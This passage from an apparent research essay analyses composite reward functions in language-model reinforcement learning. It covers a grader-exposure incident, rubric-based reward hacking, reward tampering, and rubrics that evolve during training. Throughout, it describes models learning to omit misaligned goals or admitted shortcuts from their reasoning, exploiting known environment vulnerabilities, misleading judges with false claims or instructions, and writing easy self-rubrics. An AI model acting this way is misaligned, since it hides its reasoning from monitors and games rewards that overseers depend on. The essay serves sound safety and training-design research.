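OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects. First, seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores. Graders with and without access to it agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. Second, a score for how well monitors can use the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found this score unaffected, but it didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

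The comparison of graders is close to a direct test of whether $J(s'(y))$ differs from $J(s(y))$. It shows that any average difference is small, but ordinary disagreement between graders limits how small a difference the test can detect. Redwood Research points out that if two graders with slightly different prompts disagree 3% of the time, the comparison can't rule out that the reasoning changes the result 1% of the time.

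A rare effect could still matter if it fell on the wrong rollouts. In Redwood Research's hypothetical scenario, the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. The model could then learn not to mention such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitoring score wouldn't fall. The scenario involves 0.1% of 1.5% of rollouts, which is 1.5 in 100,000. (The review gives ten times that figure, apparently by a slip.)

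Even this small share can involve many tokens because the training runs are very large. Redwood Research guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If reasoning changed the score for 1% of the affected rollouts, those rollouts would contain about 1.5 billion tokens. At the scenario's 0.1%, they would contain about 150 million. OpenAI tested how much grading of this kind it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and they didn't substantially change the properties OpenAI studied. Redwood Research finds this compelling for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but thinks that rare mentions of misaligned goals might change at a different speed.

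It also suggests that a better measurement would be the average difference between the rewards with and without access to reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training. If that ratio were one in ten thousand, training on $N$ rollouts might change the reasoning about as much as training on $N/10{,}000$ rollouts in which the reasoning determined the entire reward. This assumes the effects scale linearly, and Redwood Research knows of no strong evidence against that.

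An average over the whole run could still miss the effect of a small reward difference if the algorithm normalizes within small groups, as GRPO does. Suppose three rollouts get 0.70 and a fourth gets 0.67 because the grader marked down its reasoning. The fourth has an advantage of $-1.5$, the same as if its reward were 0.20. A tiny change to the reward function can therefore produce as large an update as a big change would, wherever the other scores are tied.

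The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis and says the evidence removes about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have raised. The reviewer tentatively gives a 3% chance that the exposure taught the models to leave out misaligned goals or other worrying things. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, though it relies partly on statements for which OpenAI did not share supporting evidence.

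#### A misdirected penalty for shortcuts

The same kind of error could do more damage if the exposed scorer were meant to detect misbehavior. Suppose the coding agent's developers add a penalty for shortcuts but mistakenly apply it to the reasoning instead of the code. Two rollouts hard-code the expected output, pass the tests and would each get 0.78 without the penalty. One mentions the trick in its reasoning and loses 0.3. Their rewards are 0.48 and 0.78, and their advantages under GRPO are $-0.71$ and $+0.71$. Training therefore makes the rollout that doesn't mention the trick more likely.

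Even if we again describe the scorer as unchanged and its input as wrong, the reward as a function of the rollout is different, because it now depends on whether the model admits to a shortcut. A grader assessing some other quality may largely ignore the reasoning it receives, but a penalty for shortcuts responds to exactly what honest reasoning reveals. The damage from a wiring error therefore depends on what the grader assesses as well as on the share of samples exposed.

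Google states in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, but that it does use what they find to harden its training environments (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*). This keeps the monitor out of $r$, but the monitor can still affect training indirectly, because developers change the environments in response to its findings. Redwood Research warns more generally that selecting against observed reward hacking may push a model towards hacks that are more likely to go undetected.

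#### Pressure on reasoning that no grader reads

Training can still affect the reasoning even when the pipeline is wired correctly. Most reward models score only the final response, but *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* found that repeated patterns emerged in the reasoning as well. The same network generates both, so an update that reinforces a pattern in the answer can also strengthen it in the reasoning.

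The training objective can also affect the reasoning through terms outside $r$. It often includes a KL penalty, which discourages drift from the reference model and can apply to every token the model writes. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about vulnerabilities in a coding environment and explicitly asked the models not to exploit them. The models learned to exploit them anyway. The model's reasoning didn't match its actions in the run with a KL penalty, but it did in the run without one. One possible explanation is that the reference model would rarely write out a plan to cheat, so the penalty discourages writing such a plan even when cheating increases the reward. A comparison of two runs is only weak evidence for this.

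Redwood Research also thinks that Anthropic's accidental exposures are not the main reason Anthropic's models seem to write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. It guesses that the models don't distinguish strongly between the thinking and output fields, and sometimes think in the output, where graders are supposed to look.

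## Where the intended reward function lies

Both definitions of tampering refer to what the designers intended, and so does the rule for deciding which parts of a pipeline belong to the function. Everitt and colleagues assume that the intended function, $\Theta_*$, fits the same template as the implemented one. This assumption holds in the gridworld, but it may not hold for the coding agent. The agent's template is $F(0.5\,T + 0.3\,J + 0.2\,M) - P$, and it is far from clear that any choice of tests, rubric and weights would reward exactly what its developers want.

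The developers might intend an outcome in the world, a correct total reward, or a correct score from each scorer. Their intention might also be too indefinite to call a function. To compare these answers, suppose the agent fixes the bug, but its new code doesn't handle errors. Its final message contains a false claim that the code handles them. The judge could check the claim against the code change, but it accepts it and returns 0.8 instead of 0.3, which adds 0.15 to the reward.

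### An outcome in the world

The developers presumably want the bug fixed, the software to stay easy to maintain, and the user to know what changed. Some of these outcomes only become known months later, and no part of the pipeline computes a function of them, so on this view every scorer is a proxy for the intended reward function.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares the verdicts of the judge that supplies the training reward with those of a reference judge, the "golden verifier". Both only approximate an ideal judge that nobody can build, so they may agree on a wrong verdict. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the word "proxy" to all rewards for tasks without a verifiable signal. The word may not apply to tasks that have one, such as a maths problem with a known answer. But passing the coding agent's tests is still a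 proxy for fixing the bug, because the tests only sample the program's behaviour.

The false claim plainly exploits a proxy, because it raises the reward by 0.15 while making the outcome slightly worse by leaving the user with a false belief. But this answer doesn't show which part of the pipeline is at fault, because every part falls short of the same goal.

The post *Defining AI wireheading* suggests a way to separate some of these cases. Its example is an AI that controls the weather and gets a reward for raising air pressure. The AI *wireheads* if it manipulates a narrow measurement channel instead of moving towards the goal, and the channel then stops measuring the goal. Rigging all the barometers is wireheading by this definition. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide is also unintended, but it isn't wireheading because it changes the world on the same scale as the goal.

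The false claim is wireheading by this definition, because it changes one sentence and leaves the software alone. Other cases are borderline. The weather AI could build small domes around the barometers, then larger ones, until a single dome covered the planet. The coding agent could add misleading comments to its functions, or error handlers that catch every error and do nothing. The handlers change the software, but not in a way anyone wanted.

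### A correct total

Perhaps the developers only want $r$ to be correct. Then a scorer can be wrong as long as the others compensate. If the judge scores long messages 0.1 too high, this adds 0.03 to the reward, and a length penalty of 0.03 on the same messages makes the total correct. A team that fixed the judge but kept the penalty would make the reward for those messages 0.03 too low.

Under GRPO, replacing $r$ with $ar + b$, where $a > 0$, leaves the advantage of every rollout in a group unchanged, and $a$ and $b$ can differ from prompt to prompt. So even if the developers knew exactly which updates they wanted, many reward functions would produce them. Under GDPO, there is no single reward function $r$ that they could have intended.

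If the total is what matters, the function's input is the whole rollout, including both the code without error handling and the message that misdescribed it. The pipeline combined the two badly, so the false claim exploits a flawed reward function, which is ordinary gaming.

### A correct score from each scorer

The conclusion changes if the judge is itself meant to report whether the code meets the rubric. The relevant fact is then whether the code handles errors, and the false claim is input tampering because it corrupts the judge's information about that fact.

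The two verdicts suggest different repairs. Developers who think the total is wrong might lower the judge's weight, while those who think the agent misled the judge might remove the message from the judge's prompt or instruct the judge to check every claim against the code.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, draw a related distinction between errors in applying a rubric and flaws in the rubric itself. They trained models on medical and science questions, using one judge for the reward and a panel of three frontier models for evaluation. A *verifier failure* occurs when the training judge credits a criterion that the panel rejects. A *rubric-design limitation* occurs when strong judges who follow the rubric prefer a response that strong judges without the rubric rate worse.

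The study tracked verifier failures by measuring what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge since the last checkpoint, weighted by importance, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both made similar kinds: crediting a criterion that the response only partly met, reading in things the response never stated, and accepting content that was merely related.

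A better judge therefore helped a lot with the judge's own task but didn't fix the total. Even with the stronger judge, evaluators using the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators without it preferred the original. So anyone who assigns an intention to each part must also assign one to the choice of criteria and to how the aggregator combines them.

### No determinate function

Intent is hardest to identify in the aggregator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict what an agent would observe next in a simulated environment. A judge rates each prediction on five dimensions for a score from 5 to 25, and for some of the data a program also returns 0 or 25. After exploring various reward designs, the developers combined the two scores at 9:1. They describe this as a balance between detailed feedback and strict correctness, and they don't suggest that one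 is worth nine times as much as the other.

If the judge fails to return a valid score, the reward defaults to 0, which is below the lowest valid rubric score of 5. *Writer-R1* uses a mid-range 0.4 in the same situation. Neither number was probably meant as a judgment of how good an ungraded response is.

In the coding example, working code with a useless message and broken code with an excellent message both get 0.5, a tie that probably nobody intended. If the weight on the tests were 0.4 and the judge and reward model shared the rest, the broken code would win 0.6 to 0.4. If the weight on the tests were 0.7, the working code would win 0.7 to 0.3. One team may have written the tests and another the rubric, and the people whose preferences trained the reward model may never have seen a coding task. If somebody then picked the weights because they did well on a benchmark, there may be no fact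 about which of these rankings the developers intended.

A verdict isn't arbitrary if it holds under every weighting the developers would accept. The verdict on the tie depends on which of these weightings we use. But the false claim exploits a flaw under all of them, because any positive weight on the judge lets the claim raise the reward without improving the code.

I expect most real pipelines to need more than one of these answers. The purpose of a test suite is usually clear, so we can talk about the tests' intended function. But a coefficient of 0.3 or a fallback of 0.4 may have no intention behind it beyond making training work.

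### Intended-RF conditions for each part

An agent tampers with the reward function when it causes one of the *intended-RF conditions* to fail, whether the user stated that condition or only assumed it. These conditions typically require the agent to leave the function's source code alone and not interfere with the feedback that trains it. Formally, they are a set of state-action pairs that specifies what the agent may do in each state.

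A composite reward needs such a list for every part. For the coding agent, the lists might include:

| Part | The agent must not |
|---|---|
| Format rule and length penalty | change the code that reads the markup or counts the tokens |
| Tests | change the test files used for scoring, the test runner or the libraries they import |
| Judge | edit the rubric, or address instructions to the judge |
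| Reward model | influence the preference data in ways the developers haven't allowed |
| Aggregator | change the weights, or make a scoring call fail to get the fallback value |

Developers can settle some cases that the architecture leaves open by writing the conditions down. For example, if they forbid instructions to the judge, then the message telling the judge that reviewers have waived a criterion counts as tampering with the function.

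A single list of conditions for the whole pipeline would create conflicts. The rubric may give credit for adding a test that reproduces the bug, so the judge's conditions should allow new tests. But if the training system counts the agent's own tests towards $T$, the agent helps choose the tests it is graded on. With separate lists, the agent can add tests for the judge to read while the training system computes $T$ from the original files.

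$C_k$ is the set of allowed pairs for part $k$. If each scorer has its own intended function, the agent has to stay inside the intersection of these sets. This is too strict if only the total matters. For example, when the format is wrong, $r = -P$ whatever the tests return, so an agent that edits the tests in a badly formatted rollout goes outside $C_T$ without changing its reward.

The agent can also stay inside every set and still get the wrong total. That isn't tampering, because the agent did nothing to cause the mismatch. Everitt and colleagues set this problem aside. Their methods remove incentives to tamper but don't show how to specify a good reward function.

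### Correct parts and a wrong total

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies such a mismatch in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on clinical questions, each with a long checklist of criteria. A judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was essentially the weighted share of criteria met.

They then evaluated the model with two sets of criteria from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. *Coverage* uses criteria specific to each question, which resemble the training checklists. *Appropriateness* uses criteria that practising physicians wrote and that played no part in training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. The physicians wrote the criteria, but language models applied them, and the results depended heavily on which model did so:

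| Evaluating judge | Coverage, before and after training | Appropriateness, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.6 → 32.1 | 54.1 → 26.0 |
| Doubao-lite | 38.1 → 55.8 | 78.0 → 69.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | not reported | 33.7 → 14.4 |

All three judges' scores for appropriateness fell, by 8 to 28 points. Doubao-lite's fell the least, and its scores for coverage rose the most. It comes from the same family as the judge that supplied the training reward. Answers that Doubao-lite passed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed became far more common after training.

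The researchers also compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts with physicians' labels. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.62 and the average physician scored 0.65, so the model is nearly as good a stand-in for a physician as another physician is. The physicians' score also means that they often disagree about whether a response meets a fixed criterion, which makes it harder to say that they intended a single function.

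The trained model's answers were about four times as long as before. Told "My baby has a fever," it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which asks the model not to bury the referral in verbose text. The incentive was visible before any training. When the researchers edited the original model's answers, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. (Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point.)

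The total could be wrong here even if every verdict on the checklist was correct. To test whether adding up the verdicts caused the problem, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria but changed how the criteria counted toward the score. Appropriateness ended at 34.9 instead of 26.0 when they grouped the criteria and gave credit only if every criterion in a group was met. It ended at 36.7 when the judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall score. Halving the maximum response length gave 27.1, and changing the weights gave 25.3.

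This is good evidence that the aggregation matters, but none of these versions came close to the original 54.1. The criteria seem to matter about as much. Mahmoud and colleagues had seen a similar reversal and suggested that the rubrics left out important ways to fail. Consistent with this, adding a criterion to the original checklist that the response should answer the question and stay in scope raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. The paper doesn't count this as part of its own method because the new criterion is nearly the same as what the physicians' criteria check.

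The grouping experiment also makes it harder to separate the judge from the aggregator. The researchers put the grouped criteria in the judge's prompt, and the judge returned one verdict per group. This edit to the judge's prompt changed how the criteria combine, which the aggregator is supposed to determine. Someone who assigns an intended function to each part would have to decide whether the edit repaired the judge or the aggregator.

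With the same additive reward, appropriateness on a separate set of general criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Whether a summed reward matches what people want apparently depends partly on the task.

### What a length penalty is for

All of these rubric-trained models also had a length penalty, which started at 4,096 tokens and reached 0.5 at the limit of 8,192. The answers averaged 11,700 characters, probably around 3,000 tokens, so the penalty would not have applied to most of them. The researchers left it out of their validation scores, which suggests they saw it as a training aid, not part of what makes an answer good.

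A penalty can also express something the developers want. Generating tokens takes time and money, and the coding agent's developers might accept slightly worse work for much shorter rollouts. In that case $P$ belongs in the intended reward function. But they might have added $P$ only because the judge and the reward model are biased towards long messages. The test is whether the developers would keep $P$ if both scorers were replaced with ones that lacked this bias. They would keep it if they wanted to save time and money, and delete it if they were only correcting the bias.

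The formula is the same in both cases, but a penalty that corrects a bias has no intended function of its own. It makes sense only as part of a correct total, because its right value is the size of the other scorers' error. If they score a long message 0.05 too high, the penalty should be 0.05.

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, tried a length penalty for the second reason. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long documents, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning. The reward was the share of rubric items the answer satisfied. Reinforcement learning made the reasoning and the answers longer, and the model failed somewhat more often on items about avoiding hallucination. Suspecting reward hacking, they penalized reasoning longer than 8,000 tokens, with the reward falling to zero at 16,000.

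They also tried a different change. CL-bench, the benchmark they used, counts a task as solved only if the answer satisfies every rubric item, and they write that they care more about this than about the share of items. They therefore trained another version on the average of the two:

$$r = \frac{0.5}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[r_i] + 0.5 \prod_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[r_i]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[r_i]$ is 1 if the answer satisfies item $i$ and 0 otherwise, so the product is 1 only if the answer satisfies all $N$ items.

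| Version | CL-bench accuracy | Median reasoning, tokens | Median answer, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.80% | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| Share of items | 24.60% | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| Share of items, with length penalty | 20.91% | 4,012 | 1,754 |
| Share of items averaged with all-or-nothing term | 22.80% | 14,398 | 2,116 |

With the penalty, accuracy fell from 24.6% to 20.91%, below its level before reinforcement learning. Median reasoning length fell to about half the length at which the penalty begins, so the model typically shortened its reasoning far more than was needed to avoid the penalty. Wu and colleagues suggest that some tasks need many reasoning steps. If so, much of the extra length was useful work, and the bias the penalty corrected was smaller than they thought.

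Someone who wanted to save money could count the same result as a success, because the reasoning was 62% shorter, with a loss of 3.7 points. Whether the penalty improved the reward function can't be determined from these numbers alone. It depends on whether the penalty was meant to reduce the expense of long reasoning or to fix another problem that the length was only a symptom of.

The all-or-nothing term moved the reward closer to what the researchers said they cared about, but the model did worse on that measure. They attribute this to an all-or-nothing reward being too sparse to learn from. Everitt and colleagues say that intended rewards *encourage completion* of the intended task, which a reward can do without measuring completion. The reward function a developer intends to train on can therefore differ, for good reasons, from the function of outcomes they want. Each comparison comes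 from a small ablation, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Treating scores as evidence

Instead of treating the scores as the reward or ingredients of it, an agent could treat them as evidence about what the developers want. Everitt and colleagues call this *direct learning*. The agent tries to maximize $R(S; \Theta_*)$ itself. It doesn't know $\Theta_*$, so it starts with a prior $P(\Theta_*)$ and updates it on data $D$ from the user. At least conceptually, there is no implemented reward function to tamper with. In the gridworld, an agent that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal, and collects them.

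Suppose the coding agent thinks it equally likely that the developers do or don't care about error handling. It submits code without any, and the judge gives a high score. If the judge would do this 20% of the time when the developers care and 80% of the time when they don't, the agent should now be 80% confident that they don't care:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

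Now suppose the agent's message had told the judge that reviewers had waived the criterion, and that this earns a high score 90% of the time whatever the developers want. A high score is then equally likely under both hypotheses, so the agent's confidence stays at 50%. A high score obtained by misleading the judge gives the agent no information about what the developers want, and the agent has no reason to seek it.

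This depends on the likelihood $P(D \mid \Theta_*, S, A)$, which describes how the scores come about. Neither $\Theta_*$ nor the true reward is observable, so the agent can't learn this likelihood from data and the designers have to supply it. If they forgot that messages can mislead the judge and used 20% and 80% for every message, the agent would conclude from the judge's approval that nobody cares about error handling. With several scorers, they would also need to model how the scores depend on each other. The coding judge reads the test log, so treating $T$ and $J$ as independent evidence would count some information twice.

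Other assumptions are that the data does not affect the world directly, does not help predict how the world will change, and does not enter the reward. The coding pipeline as it stands violates the last assumption, because its reward is a combination of the scores. Even when all the assumptions hold, the agent may seek more information than people want to give. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

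Shan and Shao apply a milder version of the idea to rubrics. They treat the rubric for a prompt as one draw from, or one estimate of, a distribution over possible criteria. Reward hacking then resembles overfitting, since the model learns the peculiarities of a single estimate. One could sample several rubrics and average their rewards, and ordinary training could use the result because it is still a single number. This should help when the rubrics have different gaps, but not when they share one, such as failing to penalize a buried referral.

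### The intention as a fact about the world

Direct learning still gives $\Theta_*$ its own node, separate from the environment. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses an alternative formalism that has no such node. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Reward is easier to earn as a banker. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its own reward function by choosing whom to ask. If the parents always agree, asking only reveals which kind of world the child lives in.

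In the second case the learning process is *uninfluenceable*. Let $\mu$ be the environment, $\xi$ the prior over environments, and $h$ the complete history of actions and observations. A learning process $\rho$ gives a probability for each reward function $R$ after each history. It is uninfluenceable if there is a rule $\eta$ from environments to probabilities of reward functions such that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

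In other words, the agent finds out which environment it is in, and the environment determines the reward function.

In *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Armstrong (2020) relates this formalism to Everitt and colleagues' diagrams. For uninfluenceable processes, the pair $(\mu, \eta)$ plays the same role as Everitt's environment and $\Theta_*$ together. Each pair determines both the observations and the reward function. But the elements don't match one to one, because Armstrong's environment contains more information than Everitt's, and $\eta$ contains less than $\Theta_*$.

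In the example of the parents, "banker" would be the value of $\Theta_*$ in Everitt's version, and the environment would describe everything else. In Armstrong's version, the environment already includes the fact that both parents will say "banker", and $\eta$ contains only the rule that the child should do what they say.

So we can move information about the intention from one element to the other without changing any observation or reward, and no experiment on the agent could show where it belongs. Suppose the coding project has a contribution guide that requires error handling. The developers could copy the requirement into $\Theta_*$, or they could leave it in the repository, as part of the environment, and intend only that the agent follow the guide. Every rollout that doesn't modify the guide would deserve the same reward either way.

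The two accounts differ if the agent can edit the guide. A rule to follow the guide as it stands at the end of the rollout would let the agent choose its own standard. The developers can avoid this by specifying the version that existed before the rollout began.

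## Reward parts that change during training

In the coding agent example so far, the tests, rubric and weights have stayed the same throughout training unless the agent tampered with them. Some developers now deliberately change parts of the reward during training, often in response to what the model writes. Anyone describing "the reward function" of such a pipeline has to specify which training step they mean.

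### A separate node for each training step

In Everitt and colleagues' $\Theta_t$, the index $t$ counts time steps within an episode. For changes during training we need an index $n$ that counts updates to the model's weights. Let $\pi_n$ be the policy at step $n$, $y_n$ its rollouts and $r_n$ their rewards. If the developers revise the reward in response to the rollouts, the diagram contains the path

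$$\pi_n \to y_n \to \Theta_{n+1} \to r_{n+1} \to \pi_{n+2}$$

The later policy produces new rollouts, which change the reward again. A single node $\Theta$ for the whole run would turn this path into a loop.

Using a separate $\Theta_n$ for each step removes the loop only if no part of the reward changes during a step. If the coding agent can read the test files while it works, and the developers then use its rollouts to write new criteria for scoring those same rollouts, the tests and the rubric need separate nodes even within one step, because merging them would create a loop. Merging them would also create a loop if an agent reads the rubric and rewrites the tests.

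A single $\Theta_n$ also obscures when and why each part changes. The same developers might retrain the reward model every 500 steps and change the length limit once. They can always list the current value of every part, but nobody can tell from "$\Theta$ changed at step 900" whether the agent's outputs, a fixed schedule or somebody's decision changed it.

### Criteria written from the rollouts they score

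Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long research reports. Before training, they ran a search for each question and had a language model turn the results into initial criteria, which stay in force throughout. Whenever the question comes up in training, four things happen:

1. The policy writes eight reports.
2. GPT-4.1 reads all eight, with their search results and the existing criteria, and proposes new criteria. Positive ones describe strengths that the rubric misses. Negative ones describe faults, such as copying passages verbatim to raise the citation score.
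3. GPT-4.1-mini scores the reports on all the criteria, old and new, and the training system uses the scores to update the policy.
4. The system deletes any added criterion on which all eight reports scored the same. Of the rest, it keeps the five whose scores vary most.

The agent's output therefore affects the reward parameter within the same step, $y_n \to \Theta^J_n \to r_n$, where $\Theta^J$ contains the judge's rubric. The output also influences later steps through the criteria that survive. If the coding agent's rubric worked this way, one rollout that added a test reproducing the bug could lead to a criterion for such tests, and the other rollouts in the group would lose credit. Each rollout's reward would then depend on the other rollouts even before GRPO compared their rewards.

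Training ran for 4,000 steps, or 14.5 passes through the questions, so the rubric for any one question could change about once every 276 steps. The researchers switched off the citation scorer after step 650 because its score had levelled off and its API calls slowed training. They switched it back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. The model's outputs also affected the reward function in this case, but through the researchers' decisions.

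Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The best earlier open model scored 50.0, and OpenAI's Deep Research scored 64.9. The evolving criteria account for only a small part of the gain. Without them, the average was up to 2 points lower, though this difference grew as training went on.

An evolving rubric can penalize flaws that the initial criteria do not cover. In a toy experiment, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey paper. The rubric initially had one criterion, that the response should mention the first paper on the topic. Some responses contained irrelevant Python code, which this criterion did not penalize. The rubric later changed to penalize the code, and the code became rarer.

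Deleting criteria with uniform scores is the main safeguard against trivial ones, since every report satisfies a trivial criterion. But the rule also deletes useful criteria once they have worked. When reports stop containing code, the criterion against code has uniform scores and is deleted. Nothing then penalizes code until it reappears and GPT-4.1 detects it. The permanent initial criteria limit this loss. *MetaRubric* (2026) similarly preserves the initial rubric's requirements while it revises criteria in response to the policy's errors.

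*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu's negative criteria as closing loopholes as the policy discovers them, so the policy has to find a loophole first. *RubricArmor* (2026) objects to dynamic rubrics for this reason, and instead simulates reward hacking and repairs the rubric before training starts.

### A judge and a rubric generator that train each other

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train both the model that writes the rubrics and the judge that applies them. Their method, Rubric-ARM, uses a fixed dataset of paired responses with labels showing which is better. It alternates between two phases, with a new portion of the data in each round:

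- *Judge phase.* The rubric generator stays frozen and writes one rubric per pair, which the system stores and reuses. The judge earns a reward for picking the preferred response.
- *Generator phase.* The judge stays frozen. The generator earns 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the right choice and 0 otherwise.

If we treat the generator as the agent, its rubrics affect the judge's weights in one phase, and those weights determine its reward in the next. The model that will eventually answer users can't affect the judge's weights, because it trains only after the judge and the generator are finished. But the standard it has to meet can still change. In Xu and colleagues' online training, the judge compares each response with a reference response from the current policy, so the reference changes as the policy does, even though the judge and the generator stay fixed.

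Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 on benchmarks for judges, compared with 70.1 for an earlier generator and judge trained without reinforcement learning. Training the generator before the judge in each round lowered Rubric-ARM's average to 72.4. Xu and colleagues explain that a generator gets a noisy learning signal when it tries many different rubrics, whereas the only noise for a judge using stored rubrics comes from its own uncertainty.

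The judge also earns a reward for addressing every criterion, and the average fell to 72.6 without it. This reward keeps the judge from skipping criteria, but it doesn't ensure that the criteria are good. The generator's own reward has to ensure that, because a criterion that both responses meet doesn't help the judge choose between them. But when the judge would have chosen correctly anyway, the generator earns the full reward for any rubric.

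Xu and colleagues decide in advance when to switch phases. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) base the timing on the policy's results. They had found that with fixed phases, the share of groups in which every rollout got the same reward stayed around 30% until step 800, then rose to 44% by step 1,000. Their method, RACE, switches to training rubrics when too many groups get uniformly high rewards, and switches back when the rubrics stop improving. It beat the best fixed schedule on all eight of their tasks. The agent's outputs therefore affect both when and how the rubric changes.

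In RACE, one model writes both the responses and the rubrics, while the judge stays frozen. Every policy update therefore also changes the rubric generator, even in phases meant to train only the policy. A rubric earns reward by separating two responses that an earlier rubric barely distinguished, so a trivial rubric earns nothing. But the earlier rubric's scores determine which response counts as better, or an arbitrary rule does if the scores are tied, so a new rubric may be rewarded for preferring the worse response.

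### Rubrics the policy writes for itself

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, put the rubric inside the rollout. The policy writes a rubric for the task and then an answer. A judge trained beforehand checks the answer against the policy's own rubric and against a "golden" rubric from the dataset. The reward is

$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{gold}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{self}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}}$$

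The judge and the golden rubrics stay fixed during reinforcement learning, but the model writes a new rubric in every rollout. One part of the output therefore directly sets the standard by which the rest is rewarded. Under the rule that the function consists of what developers fix for all the rollouts they compare, this rubric is an input. Eight rollouts for the same prompt have eight rubrics, and the function is the instruction to check each answer against its own rubric.

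The obvious danger is that the policy will write criteria it can easily meet. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues make the format reward depend on the number of criteria, $m$:

$$R_{\text{format}} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|m - 10|}{5}\right)$$

The reward for the number of criteria is highest at ten, the most common number in the dataset, and falls to zero at 5 and 15. This discourages very short rubrics but not easy ones. Suppose two rollouts contain the same answer, with a golden score of 0.8. One has ten hard criteria and meets 70% of them, for a total reward of $0.24 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.79$. The other has ten trivial criteria and meets them all, for $0.24 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.94$. The golden rubric penalizes a bad rubric only to the extent that the bad rubric makes the answer worse.

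On three instruction-following benchmarks, the method averaged 57.88, compared with 54.01 for a model that reasoned freely and was trained only on the golden rubric. Training on $R_{\text{self}}$ without $R_{\text{gold}}$ gave 57.17, slightly better than the 56.81 from $R_{\text{gold}}$ without $R_{\text{self}}$.

The rubrics themselves got worse, however, when the model was trained on self-written ones. When a separate judge used the model's rubrics to compare responses, its accuracy was 71.74% with rubrics from before reinforcement learning, 74.55% with those from after training on the golden rubric and 68.13% with those from after training on self-written ones. Yu and colleagues think self-scoring produces cues suited to the model's own writing instead of generally useful criteria. The drop could also reflect a drift towards easier criteria. Training lasted only about 90 steps, which gives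 little evidence of where a longer run would end.

### When the list of scorers varies

In all of these designs, the reward's parts could be listed in advance. That is not true of *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a language-model agent chooses a scorer for each task from a library. If nothing suitable exists, the agent downloads a reward model or writes a checking program, tests it and adds it to the library, so $\Theta$ has no fixed length.

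In the formal description, the selecting agent receives both the question and the response, so the policy could in principle influence which scorer the agent selects. Training with this system raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score across several kinds of tasks from 37.8 to 41.7, compared with 39.9 when GPT-5 judged everything.

### Intended influence and tampering

A causal diagram of DR Tulu has a path from the agent's output through the rubric to the reward, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the rubric. It would look the same if the agent were hacking the rubric file. But the developers want the agent's reports to influence the rubric, and Everitt and colleagues count influence as tampering only if it makes an intended-RF condition fail.

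With an evolving rubric, the conditions might let a coding agent influence the criteria through how it fixes bugs but forbid it from writing text aimed at the rubric generator. A code comment claiming that good solutions don't need error handling would then count as tampering. DR Tulu's generator reads the full rollouts, so such text could reach it.

Under a more formal test from Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy doesn't affect the expected reward function. DR Tulu fails this test by design, because different reports are supposed to lead to different criteria. The test therefore can't distinguish intended influence from abuse.

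An unriggable reward process can still lead to bad behaviour. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if it wins. Before the toss, the agent can invert the rule so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. A White victory has a 50% chance of being rewarded either way, so the process is unriggable, but an agent that inverts the rule can earn its reward by losing on purpose.

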